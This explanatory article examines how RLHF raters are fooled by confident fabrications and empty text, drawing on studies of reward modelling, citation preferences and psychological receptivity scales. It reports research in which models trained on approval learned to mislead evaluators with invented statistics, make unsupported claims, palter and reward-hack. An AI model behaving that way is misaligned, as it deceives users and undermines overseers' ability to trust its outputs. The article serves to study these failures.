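# How raters differ in being taken in by fluent nonsense, and what that does to preference data

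## What fluent nonsense is and how a rating becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgments of which answer is better. A developer pays or asks these people, called raters, to compare model answers, and the records of their choices are called preference data. Raters usually judge quickly, on what they can see, and some text looks far better informed than it is. Psychologists have found that people differ in how easily such text impresses them. If raters differ in the same way, the more impressionable ones may be teaching models to write it.

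A rater might be asked to compare two answers to the question of whether vitamin C prevents colds. One says plainly that it probably doesn't for most people, though a daily dose may shorten a cold slightly. The other is longer and better written. It opens with a firm yes and cites an invented 2014 trial in Zurich, in which 11,000 adults took a gram a day and caught 38% fewer colds. The rater has perhaps three minutes to read both and click on one, with no instruction to look anything up.

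### From a click to a model's habits

Lambert's (2026) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect raters' comparisons of answers and use them to fit a reward model, usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a question and an answer into a single score. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The reward model stands in for the raters in this last step, so their earlier mistakes affect the scores of answers they never read.

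The record of a comparison holds a question, two answers and a mark showing which one the rater preferred. It doesn't show whether either answer is true or why the rater chose as they did. Lambert points out that the "chosen" answer need only be better than the alternative, and that both may be wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, includes a real pair from PRISM, a public dataset of human feedback. The question was who the president of South Africa is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma", who had already left office. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the rater preferred it. Unlike in the vitamin C pair, the correct answer was also the fuller and more polished one, so we can't tell which quality won the rater over.

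To turn choices into scores, most developers use a model that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here r_A and r_B are the rewards of the two answers. If the rewards are equal, the rater has a 50% chance of choosing either answer, and the chance of choosing A rises towards 100% as r_A exceeds r_B by more. Fitting the reward model means looking for the rewards that make the raters' actual choices most probable. Only the difference between rewards matters, so adding ten points to every answer's reward doesn't change the probabilities.

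Inverting the formula gives the reward lead implied by a given split of votes. If 60% of raters choose the answer with the invented trial, its lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, so it earns the higher reward even though 40% of raters got the vitamin C question right. If 75% choose it, the lead is about 1.10.

In practice, a single reward model is fitted to all the questions together. Liu and colleagues show that in the simplest case this amounts to a logistic regression on the differences between the two answers' features. So if winning answers across a dataset tend to contain named studies and exact percentages, the model will learn to reward those features, even on questions that have nothing to do with vitamins. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem because it relies on the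 same Bradley-Terry link between votes and rewards.

The effect of a 0.41 lead in reward depends on how strongly the developer optimises the model for reward, and Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out this relationship in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. The standard training objective maximises reward while penalising drift from the starting model. Its exact solution multiplies each answer's starting probability by e^(βr) and rescales, where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the optimisation. For the vitamin C pair, this multiplies the odds of the fabrication against the accurate answer by 1.5^β. If the starting model gives the fabrication one time in five and the accurate answer otherwise, the fabrication's share rises from 20% to 27% with β at 1, 66% with β at 5, and 94% with β at 10. This is a toy case with two possible answers, and real algorithms only approximate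 the formula, but it shows how a modest majority among raters can lead a model to give their preferred answer almost every time.

Some developers also use the reward model without further training, by drawing several answers and keeping the one with the highest score. Only the ranking matters then, so a fabrication that leads by 0.41 does as much harm as one that leads by 4. In the toy case, keeping the highest-scoring of ten answers returns the fabrication 89% of the time.

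The same mathematics limits the damage. If the starting model almost never invents a trial, training has little to amplify. At β = 1, a 1% share of answers with invented trials becomes about 1.5%. But Shapira and colleagues show that under strong optimisation, a few bad answers with extremely high scores can raise the overall rate of bad answers even when good answers score higher on average, so checking average rewards is not quite enough to rule out such an increase.

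Their paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief. The derivation above applies to any behaviour that one can flag in an answer, including fabrication. Their experiments found that reward gaps were common and did shift behaviour, but these findings apply less readily to fabrication because the experiments measured agreement.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured something closer to fabrication. It varied the information a shopping assistant had about a product feature that the customer wanted. When the assistant had no information about the feature, a version of Llama-3-8b claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of cases before RLHF and 84.5% after. When the information showed that the feature was missing or unsuitable, the rate of positive claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The training aimed at immediate user satisfaction,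 which makes this a harsher test than a developer with careful rating guidelines would run. The experiment also compares models, not raters, so it cannot show which raters' judgments caused the increase.

### Lies, indifference and unclarity

Calling the Zurich trial a lie would not be quite right. The standard account of how lying differs from bullshit comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who argued in *On bullshit* (1988) that a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to lead people away from it. A bullshitter says whatever suits the purpose, and Frankfurt took this "indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit. His example is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the Founding Fathers and divine guidance mainly to look like a patriot, not to deceive anyone about American history. What such a speaker says may be true. Philosophers still use the distinction,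 and Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call the attitude "alethic indifference", meaning indifference to truth and falsity.

Frankfurt also thought that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances require people to talk about things they do not know. That fairly describes a language model given a question its training did not equip it to answer. But his definition depends on the speaker's state of mind, which a rater cannot see, and whether a language model has one is disputed. Liang and colleagues instead treat the probability a model assigns to a statement as its belief, and measure how closely the model's assertions follow it. The weaker the correlation, the higher the score on what they call the Bullshit Index. They concluded that training in the shopping experiment had weakened the link between the facts and the model's claims more than it had confused the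 model about the facts.

In *Deeper into Bullshit*, a reply to Frankfurt, the philosopher G. A. Cohen defined one kind of bullshit by the text rather than the speaker. His main case is "unclarifiable unclarity", writing so obscure that no clear version of it would still be a version of what the author wrote. An honest person can write it or repeat it. Cohen's test is to add a "not" to the sentence. If it sounds exactly as plausible as before, nobody has grasped a claim in it.

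Fluent nonsense is well-formed, impressive text that either has no clear meaning or was written without regard for truth.

### Empty, false or dressed up

That definition takes in cases which people often run together, and which trip up a reader in different ways.

Some fluent nonsense is meaningless. *On the reception and detection of pseudo-profound bullshit* (Pennycook, Cheyne and colleagues, 2015) used sentences such as "Wholeness quiets infinite phenomena", which a computer program had assembled from buzzwords. Adding a "not" to that sentence loses no meaning. Its grammar still suggests that somebody had a point to make, whereas the same words in random order would be gibberish.

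The Zurich trial is a confident fabrication, which is a false or invented claim stated without hedging. Unlike fluent nonsense, the claim has a clear meaning and a negation that means something different, and a search of the medical literature would expose it.

Fluent nonsense can also consist of true statements. Some of it is harmless padding, but some is misleading. Liang and colleagues give the example of an investment assistant that mentions a fund's strong past returns and leaves out the high risks. *What's Wrong with Bullshit* (2024), a philosophical paper, calls cases like this "truth-tracking" bullshit and cites graphs that plot correct data deceptively. Hedged language can belong here too. "Studies suggest it may help" sounds careful, but it commits the writer to nothing if no particular studies support it. The hedge in the plain vitamin C answer is useful because it shows the reader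 which part is uncertain.

A rater can catch a meaningless sentence just by asking what it claims, but that doesn't help with the Zurich trial, where the rater needs either some medical knowledge or the time and inclination to check. Seeing through a dressed-up truth takes a third skill, noticing what the writer left out. A person who is good at one of these may not be good at the others.

Psychologists studying receptivity have mainly used meaningless statements, and Pennycook and colleagues warn that they examined only one type of bullshit among many. The nonsense in preference data, however, is mostly fabrication, since current language models seldom write meaningless sentences but do invent sources, dates and figures. Using a person's score on meaningless sentences to judge their reliability as a rater is therefore an inference until somebody measures both in the same people.

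### Generous raters and confused raters

There is a further trap in reading such scores. Suppose that two raters, Ana and Ben, each score a set of accurate answers and a set of fabricated ones from 1 to 5, with these averages:

| Rater | Accurate answers | Fabricated answers | Difference | Likely choice in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 4.8 | 4.0 | +0.8 | Accurate |
| Ben | 3.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | Fabricated |

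Ana has what psychologists call a response bias, a general readiness to accept things or rate them highly whatever their quality. Ben gives lower scores overall but ranks the answers in the wrong order. He fails at discrimination (called sensitivity in signal detection theory), the ability to tell good statements from bad ones. Ben's choices, not Ana's, would teach a reward model to favour fabrications, although Ana looks more gullible if you look only at the scores for fabricated answers.

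This kind of response bias appears in real data. In one of their studies, Pennycook and colleagues asked 114 people how profound they found mundane statements such as "Newborn babies require constant attention". About four-fifths of the ratings were the lowest possible. But 22 people gave ratings high enough to count as statistical outliers, and they also rated the meaningless statements higher than the other participants did. A receptivity score is a person's mean rating of meaningless statements, so it mixes a general tendency to give high ratings with a failure to tell meaningless statements from meaningful ones.

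When a rater compares two answers side by side, the rater's generosity mostly cancels out, because adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change which is higher. Generosity can affect the result when raters score answers one at a time. Lambert describes a simple way to make pairs from such scores, which is to match the highest-scoring answer to a question with a lower-scoring one. If Ben scored only the accurate answer (3.0) and Ana only the fabricated one (4.0), the fabricated answer would be marked as preferred, even though Ana would have picked the accurate answer if she had seen both.

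The vote share on a pair doesn't show how much raters differ. The 60% vote for the Zurich trial could come from a pool in which every rater falls for such a fabrication six times in ten, or one in which six raters in ten always fall for it and the other four never do. The standard Bradley-Terry fit gives the fabrication the same 0.41 in both cases because, as Liu and colleagues note, it assumes that all raters judge by the same mechanism. In the divided pool, a data team could solve most of the problem by finding the raters who always fall for the fabrication and giving their votes less weight. If all raters were equally susceptible, the team would have to change the task instead.

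The team can't learn which pool it has from simple agreement checks. When Liang and colleagues asked people to label forms of bullshit in model answers, agreement was very low, between 0.03 and 0.18 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some people may be much better at spotting it, or the categories may just be vague. High agreement can also mislead. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out that raters who work under the same conditions may lean the same way, and a quality check based on agreement would then miss their shared error.

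The case for treating susceptible raters as a separate problem depends on three questions. Do raters differ consistently across tasks in how easily they believe a fabrication? Does that difference show in preference data, which records only each rater's choices? If it does, can a developer correct for it before the reward model learns to favor fabrications?

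## Checking that ratings favour confident errors in the first place

There is little point in looking for susceptible raters unless ratings as a whole favour confident errors. The vitamin C pair is only an illustration, and real raters might not be fooled by the Zurich trial.

The cleanest test would use known-answer pairs, which are two answers to the same question, one accurate and one fabricated, checked independently of the raters. An experimenter would write the fabrication confidently, keep the answers otherwise alike and count how often raters chose it. The best-known studies are less direct. They measure which errors raters miss, which words appear in losing answers, and how models change when trained on approval. Most of the results agree, but one prominent experiment has since come into serious doubt, and another trained its models without any human raters.

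### Errors that raters miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, came closest to testing whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had five language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to sound cautious and uncertain. Two other instructions varied how complex the language was, and a baseline had no such instruction.

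Crowdworkers saw the answers but not the instructions. One group marked errors, a second scored overall quality from 1 to 5, and a third rated how assertive and how complex each answer was. The authors then labelled a sample of 300 outputs themselves, to estimate the true error rates. For factual errors, leaving out answers in which the model refused the request, the results were:

| Hidden instruction | Crowdworkers' error rate | Authors' error rate | Share of errors caught, at most |
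|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The last column is the first rate divided by the second. It is an upper limit, because some of the crowdworkers' marks may have been false alarms, and it assumes the authors' sample was typical. Crowdworkers reported the fewest factual errors in the assertive answers, where the authors found the most. Inconsistencies, where an answer misreports the material in the request, followed the same pattern.

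These crowdworkers were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. But the job paid 60p per pair of answers. At the median hourly rate of just over £13, they had less than three minutes to check both answers for seven kinds of error, so they understandably skipped the search.

The authors' own labels are the weaker evidence. They knew the hypothesis, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They also labelled only 300 outputs across five versions of the instructions, or about 60 for each, so the gap between 24.6% and 12.5% is roughly 14 errors against 6. That is too few to be sure that the assertive answers contained more mistakes. The crowdworkers labelled more outputs, and the drop in the errors they reported, from 7.1% to 2.2%, is harder to attribute to chance.

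The table probably also makes individual crowdworkers look worse than they were. In their first experiment, Hosking and colleagues combined four people's verdicts on each output by majority, counting a tie as half an error, and the tone experiment used a similar set-up. Under this rule, an error that only one person catches is not counted. If each person independently catches a share p of the errors, the combined verdicts include 3p² − 2p³ of them. Assuming that all errors are equally hard to spot and that nobody raises false alarms, the last column implies individual catch rates of about 55% for cautious answers, 30% for the baseline and 18% for assertive ones. A typical rater would still have caught an error in an assertive answer only about a third as often as in a cautious one.

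Raters may fail to penalise an error because they miss it or because they don't mind it. In the first experiment, which left the tone of the outputs alone, the researchers tried to measure how much errors count in an overall score. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 outputs, while another group scored the same outputs by whatever criteria they liked. The researchers then used a regression to estimate how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it much less.

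That result may understate the weight raters give to factual errors, because the error marks in the regression came from crowdworkers, who overlook most such errors, as the later experiment showed. A badly measured cause tends to look weaker than it is. Crowdworkers agreed closely on what counted as a refusal (0.94, where 1 is perfect agreement) but less closely on factual errors (0.64), so some of the difference in weight may come from measurement error. Raters may care a good deal about facts but seldom notice when a response gets them wrong. Either way, the scores used to train a reward model contain little information about factual accuracy.

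Hosking and colleagues also found that raters' overall impression of an answer affects how they judge its facts. As an attention check, they included answers that belonged to a different request. Crowdworkers rated these lower than the other answer in the pair over 97% of the time. But they also marked them as factually wrong more often, although pairing an answer with the wrong request doesn't change whether its facts are correct. An assertive tone could have the opposite effect, improving the overall impression so that raters mark fewer factual errors.

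Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) describe something similar in *Plausibility as Failure*, a small qualitative study. Their evaluators conflated correctness, relevance and consistency, and relied more on surface cues as the tasks became denser. But both the tasks and the scoring forms changed between rounds, so the study can't show that density caused the greater reliance on surface cues.

### What a correlation of 0.68 leaves open

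Across the outputs in the tone experiment, assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, which is high for this kind of data, and complexity correlated with it at 0.53. Hosking and colleagues say the direction of causation is hard to determine, so the correlation with assertiveness doesn't prove that raters reward confidence.

Raters may like an answer because it sounds assertive, or they may find it assertive because it is good. People judged the assertiveness, and a clear, well-ordered recipe sounds more assertive than a muddled one. A third factor may also drive both scores. For example, an answer that dodges the question sounds unassertive and deserves a low mark, so a few such answers in the data will produce a correlation even if no rater cares about tone.

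In one of the paper's examples of the last case, a model given the cautious instruction was asked how to make sloe gin. It replied that it didn't know much about sloe gin but could explain how to make regular gin. A rater who marks this answer down is rightly penalising the missing recipe. The cautious instruction raised refusals from 3.5% to 24% of answers.

Because the researchers set the tone through hidden instructions, any lower scores for cautious answers cannot have caused the caution. But the instructions also tended to make cautious answers shorter, with fewer factual claims, so raters were comparing information as well as tone. To isolate the effect of tone, an experimenter would have to write the same facts in both tones.

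On average, assertive answers scored only slightly above the baseline, while cautious answers scored lowest. Raters seem to have penalised doubt more than they rewarded confidence.

### Punishing doubt is not the same as rewarding confidence

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) found a similar imbalance in data that developers had used for training. They searched for strengtheners, which are phrases that express certainty ("I'm 100% certain it's…"), and weakeners, which express doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…"). The four preference datasets they searched included OpenAI's comparisons of web-researched answers and Anthropic's "Helpful and Harmless" collection.

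Weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the chosen ones, so hedging was associated with rejection. Strengtheners were also more common in rejected texts (2.95%) than in chosen ones (2.72%), a slight but statistically significant difference, although the researchers had expected the opposite. When raters compared a plain text directly with an emphatic one, they chose the plain text somewhat more often.

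So the raters behind these datasets marked a model down for admitting doubt, but didn't reward it for insisting. Since only differences in reward count, penalising hedges also rewards leaving them out. If raters rewarded emphasis instead, training would push a model towards "definitely" and "without question", which readers might learn to distrust. If they penalise doubt, the model drops its hedges and states its guesses as flatly as what it knows, which is much harder to notice. Fabrications already read this way. For example, "a 2014 trial in Zurich found 38% fewer colds" contains no emphatic words.

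Readers take plain statements as confident ones. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities with only the opening words of an AI's answer, and asked whether they would rely on it or look the answer up. They relied on both emphatic and plain openings nearly 90% of the time, and on hedged openings about 10% of the time.

The dataset counts are limited evidence that raters favour confident errors. The differences are small, about half a percentage point for weakeners, and about 95% of the texts contain no weakener. One of the four datasets appears from its title to be synthetic, so its "choices" may not be people's. A more serious problem is that the researchers found the phrases by pattern matching and did not check which answers were true.

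A hedge can correctly signal that an answer is poor. When Zhou and colleagues put exam questions to nine models then in use, answers with strengtheners were correct 53% of the time and those with weakeners 32%. A rater who knew nothing about the subject would do better to prefer the confident answers in a set like this, so some of the penalty for hedging may be sensible. This penalty does harm in cases like the vitamin C pair, where the accurate answer is the hedged one, and counts over whole datasets can't distinguish those cases.

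### Training a model on approval

If raters approve confident errors, a model trained on their approval should get better at producing them. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages from the QuALITY reading test, and another to solve programming problems from the APPS benchmark.

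Evaluators then judged answers from before and after the training without knowing which was which. For the reading task, 35 people hired on a freelancing site had three minutes to check the model's choice between two options, and its argument for that choice, against a passage of several thousand words. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could run their own tests on it. Evaluators earned larger bonuses for correct verdicts.

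The headline result concerns the false positive rate, the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as right:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 points |
| Reading, votes from the public site Chatbot Arena | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 points |
| Programming, two simple automatic tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 points |

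The rises of "24.1%" and "18.3%" in the paper's summary are in percentage points. In relative terms, evaluators accepted 59% more of the wrong reading answers and 62% more of the wrong programs. The share of all output that they approved rose by between 6 and 14 points, although the models had hardly become more accurate.

Some details are uncomfortably close to those of the Zurich trial. Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more persuasive. In one case it supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with made-up economic figures, and an evaluator commented, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

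These numbers now need a strong caveat. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) reported major bugs in the original paper's code. They argue that the bugs made the training unrealistic and highly prone to reward hacking, where a model earns a high score without doing what the developer wanted. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they did not find evidence for the original claims. In the LessWrong version of their article, they say they are not questioning the general idea that optimising for human feedback creates incentives to mislead people.

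The 24-point rise is no longer a reliable measure of what ordinary RLHF does to a model. The corrected run covered only one experiment, so the results of the others are in doubt but not refuted. The programming experiment was never a good fit for this question, because its reward came from two simple automatic tests used in place of human judgment.

The evaluators' verdicts are informative regardless of how the answers were produced. Before any of the disputed training, evaluators with a financial incentive to be right accepted between 41% and 47% of the wrong answers to reading questions, when random guessing would have led them to accept half. They accepted clearly more than half of the more persuasive wrong answers. So experienced readers with the source text and three minutes to judge can do worse than chance at catching a well-argued error, and most raters of model answers have no source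 text.

*Machine Bullshit* found still larger rises in its shopping experiment, but it has a different weakness, which is that a language model stood in for the human judge when its models were trained. Those models came from an earlier paper by the same group, *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which reports that Llama-3.1-70B acted as the shopper, compared pairs of conversations and picked the better service about 11,000 times. People took part in a separate study of the finished system.

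The simulated shopper couldn't see the products' features, so it had to ask the assistant. It approved false claims it couldn't check, and even a perfectly sceptical person in the same position would sometimes have done so. The experiment therefore shows what training does when the judge lacks information and gives a verdict immediately. It doesn't measure how gullible human judges are.

Within those limits, it shows which kinds of fluent nonsense such training encourages. Liang and colleagues used another language model to label the answers. In the shopping setting, unsupported claims (up 55.6%) and paltering, or using true statements to mislead (up 57.8%), rose most. The increases were only about 8% to 10% across 2,400 scenarios with 100 other kinds of assistant, so most of the damage was limited to tasks close to the one the models had trained on.

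The harm associated with paltering also grew. The researchers scored each purchase from −1, for a product without the feature the shopper needed, up to 1, for the cheapest suitable product. The drop in score associated with paltering grew from 0.49 to 0.89, while the drop associated with unsupported claims stayed between 0.5 and 0.6.

Vague phrases such as "many experts say" also increased by 26.8% in the shopping setting. This seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that hedging is penalised. One possible explanation is that a speaker who says "I'm not sure" admits ignorance, whereas one who says "many experts say" avoids commitment while still sounding informed. A study that counted both phrases as hedges would miss this difference.

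### Citations that don't support the claim

More recent evidence comes from chatbots that search the web and cite what they find. A citation can make a confident error especially convincing, because it suggests that someone has already checked the claim.

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) ran a public site where people put their own questions to two anonymous search-equipped models and voted for the answer they preferred. The site gathered 12,652 votes over seven weeks in spring 2025. The researchers then added features of the answers, such as length and number of citations, to a Bradley-Terry model to see which were associated with winning.

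Answers with more citations did better. The coefficient was 0.209, so a lead of one unit on the study's normalised scale would lift an answer's chance of winning from 50% to about 55%. For some 800 conversations, the researchers also used a language model to read the cited pages and decide whether each one supported the claim attached to it. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported the claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones. Both work out at about a 57% chance of winning, so irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect.

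The simplest explanation is that most users count the citations without opening them. This fits all the findings above, but the researchers stress that the analysis is purely correlational. Answers with many citations, relevant or not, may also cover more ground, and length had a larger coefficient than citation count (0.334). The label "irrelevant" is also broad. It covers pages on related topics, claims that go slightly further than their source, and connections that the model made up.

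Researchers judging scientific answers behave differently. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a dataset of votes by 102 researchers, and 169 from ResearchQA, whose judges came from a pool of 31 PhD-level annotators. All the judges had access to the cited sources. When the analysis controlled for the answers' length and content, a one-standard-deviation lead in citation count lowered an answer's chance of winning by 3.5 percentage points in SciArena and 6.5 in ResearchQA. Drawing on a wider spread of sources raised it by 1.8 and 11.7 points, respectively.

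In ResearchQA, an answer lost 10.1 points for mismatches between the citations in its text and its reference list. Anyone can spot a citation number with no matching entry without opening a paper, so this penalty doesn't show that experts who can look at the sources see through padding, though perhaps they do. Hou and colleagues did not measure whether the sources supported the claims, so their study doesn't show whether the experts would have caught a real paper cited for a finding it didn't report.

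The two studies also differ in what an extra citation means. In SciArena, both models worked from the same retrieved documents, so more citations didn't mean more research. In Search Arena, the models searched for themselves, and those that took in more search results also cited more sources. The public's apparent preference for citations may therefore partly be a preference for better-researched answers. Even so, the effect of citations changed sign between the studies, so there is no simple rule that people like them. The effect depends on who is judging and what they are judging, which hints that some groups of raters are easier to impress than others.

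### What an average hides

There is fairly good evidence that raters miss errors in assertive text, and decent evidence that they mark down expressed doubt, though that effect is small. Neither finding shows whether raters share these failings equally or some are much more prone to them than others. The estimate that crowdworkers catch 18% of the factual errors in assertive answers is equally consistent with both possibilities, as is the 60% vote for the Zurich trial.

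Of these researchers, only Wen and colleagues report results for each person, which they did to check that a few unusually susceptible evaluators weren't producing the whole effect. In the reading task with the first kind of reward, 71% of evaluators made more mistakes on the trained model's answers. In the programming task, nine students out of ten did, so nearly everyone seems to share this weakness.

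The 71% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. The average error rate in that reading task rose by 15.6 points, from 42.9% to 58.5%. If 11 of 35 evaluators got worse by 50 points and the other 24 were unaffected, the average would rise by 15.7 points. Each person judges a limited number of answers, so about half of the unaffected 24 would do slightly worse the second time by chance. In total, 23 of the 35, or 66%, would seem to have got worse, which isn't far from 71%. It would be hard to tell from these figures whether a third of evaluators were badly misled or all of them were mildly misled.

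The other studies can't separate the two kinds of crowd, because of how the researchers collected or analysed their data. Search Arena has 12,652 votes from a site with 11,650 users, little more than one vote per user. Hou and colleagues let the effect of citations vary by model, subject and type of question, but not by rater. Zhou and colleagues counted phrases in texts regardless of who had judged the texts. Separating the two crowds takes many judgments from each rater, on answers already known to be true or false.

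## Measuring how receptive a person is to empty statements

Since 2015, psychologists have been collecting similar judgments of single sentences rather than model answers. Participants each rate a set of sentences that the researchers know to be empty, and their average rating is their receptivity score.

People's scores vary widely, and high scorers tend to do worse on tests of reasoning. It is less clear how much of a high score comes from poor discrimination and how much from response bias, which the original studies only partly separated.

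### Random words in good grammar

Pennycook and colleagues took the ten statements of their first Bullshit Receptivity scale from two websites. One uses words from the tweets of Deepak Chopra, a doctor who writes bestsellers such as *Quantum Healing*. The other uses its author's list of profound-sounding words. Both sites randomly combine the words into grammatical sentences, such as "Imagination is inside exponential space time events".

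Participants read in the instructions that the researchers were interested in "how people experience the profound" and that the statements came from "relevant websites". Nobody told them that the statements might be meaningless. They rated each statement from 1, for no profundity at all, to 5, for a great deal, with 2 meaning "somewhat profound". Four of the five options, including 2, therefore meant that the participant found at least some profundity in a random string of words. Someone who gives four of the statements a 3 and the other six a 2 has an average score of 2.4.

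Pennycook and colleagues suspected that high scorers were going with a first impression without asking what the sentence meant. To test this, they needed a separate measure of how readily a person checks a first impression.

### The Cognitive Reflection Test

Suppose a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. If the ball costs x dollars, then x + (x + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2x = 0.10 and the ball costs five cents. The answer that comes to mind almost at once is ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

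Psychologists use the Cognitive Reflection Test to measure cognitive reflection, the tendency to check and override a wrong first answer. The decision researcher Shane Frederick published the test in 2005 with three puzzles. Each has a tempting wrong answer but is easy for anyone who sees that it needs working out. The score is the number of puzzles a person gets right. Pennycook and colleagues added four more from a later version.

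The Cognitive Reflection Test measures more than reflection. Finding the five-cent answer to its bat-and-ball problem also takes some arithmetic, and people who do well on the test tend to do well on tests of numeracy and vocabulary too. When a study reports that "reflective" people behave in some way, part of the effect may be due to general ability.

### Four studies of receptivity

Pennycook and colleagues ran four studies. Only the first used the Cognitive Reflection Test. The others used a "heuristics and biases" battery, a more varied set of problems that also have tempting wrong answers, such as problems that test for the gambler's fallacy.

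| Study | People analysed | Statements in the receptivity score | Reliability | Correlation of receptivity with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 279 Canadian students | 10 generated | 0.82 | −0.33 |
| 2 | 187 US crowdworkers | 20 generated, 10 real tweets | 0.96 | −0.34 |
| 3 | 114 US crowdworkers | 10 generated, 10 real tweets | 0.96 | −0.33 |
| 4 | 232 US crowdworkers | 10 generated | 0.89 | −0.21 |

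Reliability here is Cronbach's alpha, which approaches 1 as people who rate one statement highly become more likely to rate the others highly as well. All four values are good. (The paper gives the size of Study 4 inconsistently, but its main analyses rest on 232 people.)

The students in Study 1 rated the depth of the generated statements at 2.6 on average. Over a quarter averaged more than 3, and only 18% averaged less than 2. So most found at least some depth in the statements, and they differed in how much.

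A correlation of −0.33 is respectable for psychology but weak for judging individuals. If both scores follow a normal distribution, a student from the more reflective half of the class has about a 61% chance of being in the less receptive half, compared with 50% if the scores were unrelated. A 12-item vocabulary test predicted receptivity slightly better than reflection did, with a correlation of −0.37. Pennycook and colleagues suggest that people who know precisely what words mean are quicker to notice when the words in a sentence don't fit together.

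Study 2 tested whether people might respond oddly to computer-generated sentences but sensibly to real ones. The researchers added ten of Chopra's actual tweets, choosing vague ones such as "Nature is a self-regulating ecosystem of awareness". Participants rated the tweets a little higher than the generated statements (2.77 against 2.46), and the two sets of ratings correlated at 0.88, so whatever the scale measures is not specific to random text.

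In the same study, participants who said they trusted their intuitions were more receptive (a correlation of 0.30), but need for cognition, which is how much people say they enjoy effortful thinking, had no clear relation to receptivity (−0.13). A later sample of 543 Americans repeated both results, with correlations of 0.38 for intuition and −0.04 for need for cognition. The second correlation may be weak partly because people who agree with most questionnaire items also agree that they like to think. But adjusting for that tendency in the later sample moves it only to about −0.10, so asking people whether they enjoy thinking reveals very little about their receptivity.

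### Better detectors or stricter judges

None of this shows that reflective people can detect nonsense. They might give low marks to everything. In Study 3, Pennycook and colleagues therefore mixed the empty statements with ten motivational quotations, which are at least meaningful, and ten mundane statements. They subtracted each person's mean rating of the nonsense from the same person's mean rating of the quotations:

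discrimination score = mean rating of quotations − mean rating of nonsense

They called the result "bullshit sensitivity". Two invented raters, Carla and Dan, show how it works on four of the real items:

| Statement | Carla | Dan |
|---|---|---|
| "Hidden meaning transforms unparalleled abstract beauty" | 3 | 1 |
| "Imagination is inside exponential space time events" | 2 | 2 |
| "A river cuts through a rock, not because of its power but its persistence" | 5 | 2 |
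| "A wet person does not fear the rain" | 4 | 1 |
| Receptivity (mean of the first two) | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Discrimination (mean of the last two, minus receptivity) | 2.0 | 0.0 |

Carla distinguishes the quotations from the nonsense better than Dan does, although his lower receptivity score makes him look harder to fool. She rates the quotations two points higher than the nonsense, while he rates them no higher. Adding a point to all of Carla's ratings would raise her receptivity but not change her discrimination, which is why discrimination is calculated by subtraction.

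The score can be unfair to Dan, however. He may see that the river sentence has a meaning but find it trite. Raters judged how profound the statements were, so a person who finds mottoes trite gets the same zero as someone who can't tell them from random words, or someone who rates every statement 3.

In Study 3, the discrimination score correlated with reasoning at 0.23. Study 4 had twice as many people and equal numbers of quotations and empty statements, but the correlation in the full sample fell to 0.10, which was not statistically significant. The correlation was 0.19 and significant among the 134 participants who didn't report knowing who Chopra was. The researchers suggest that familiarity with Chopra's style may have interfered with the measure.

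The rest of the data shows where the drop came from. Because the discrimination score is a difference, its correlation with reasoning depends on how reasoning relates to each of the two parts:

r_D = (r_Q × s_Q − r_N × s_N) / s_D

Here r_Q and r_N are the correlations of reasoning with the ratings of quotations and of nonsense, s_Q and s_N are the standard deviations of those ratings, and s_D is the standard deviation of the difference. For Study 4 this gives (−0.14 × 0.67 + 0.21 × 0.82) / 0.81, or 0.10. If the correlation with nonsense had been −0.33, as in Study 3, the result would have been 0.22. So the weaker correlation between reasoning and nonsense ratings in Study 4 also lowered the correlation between reasoning and discrimination.

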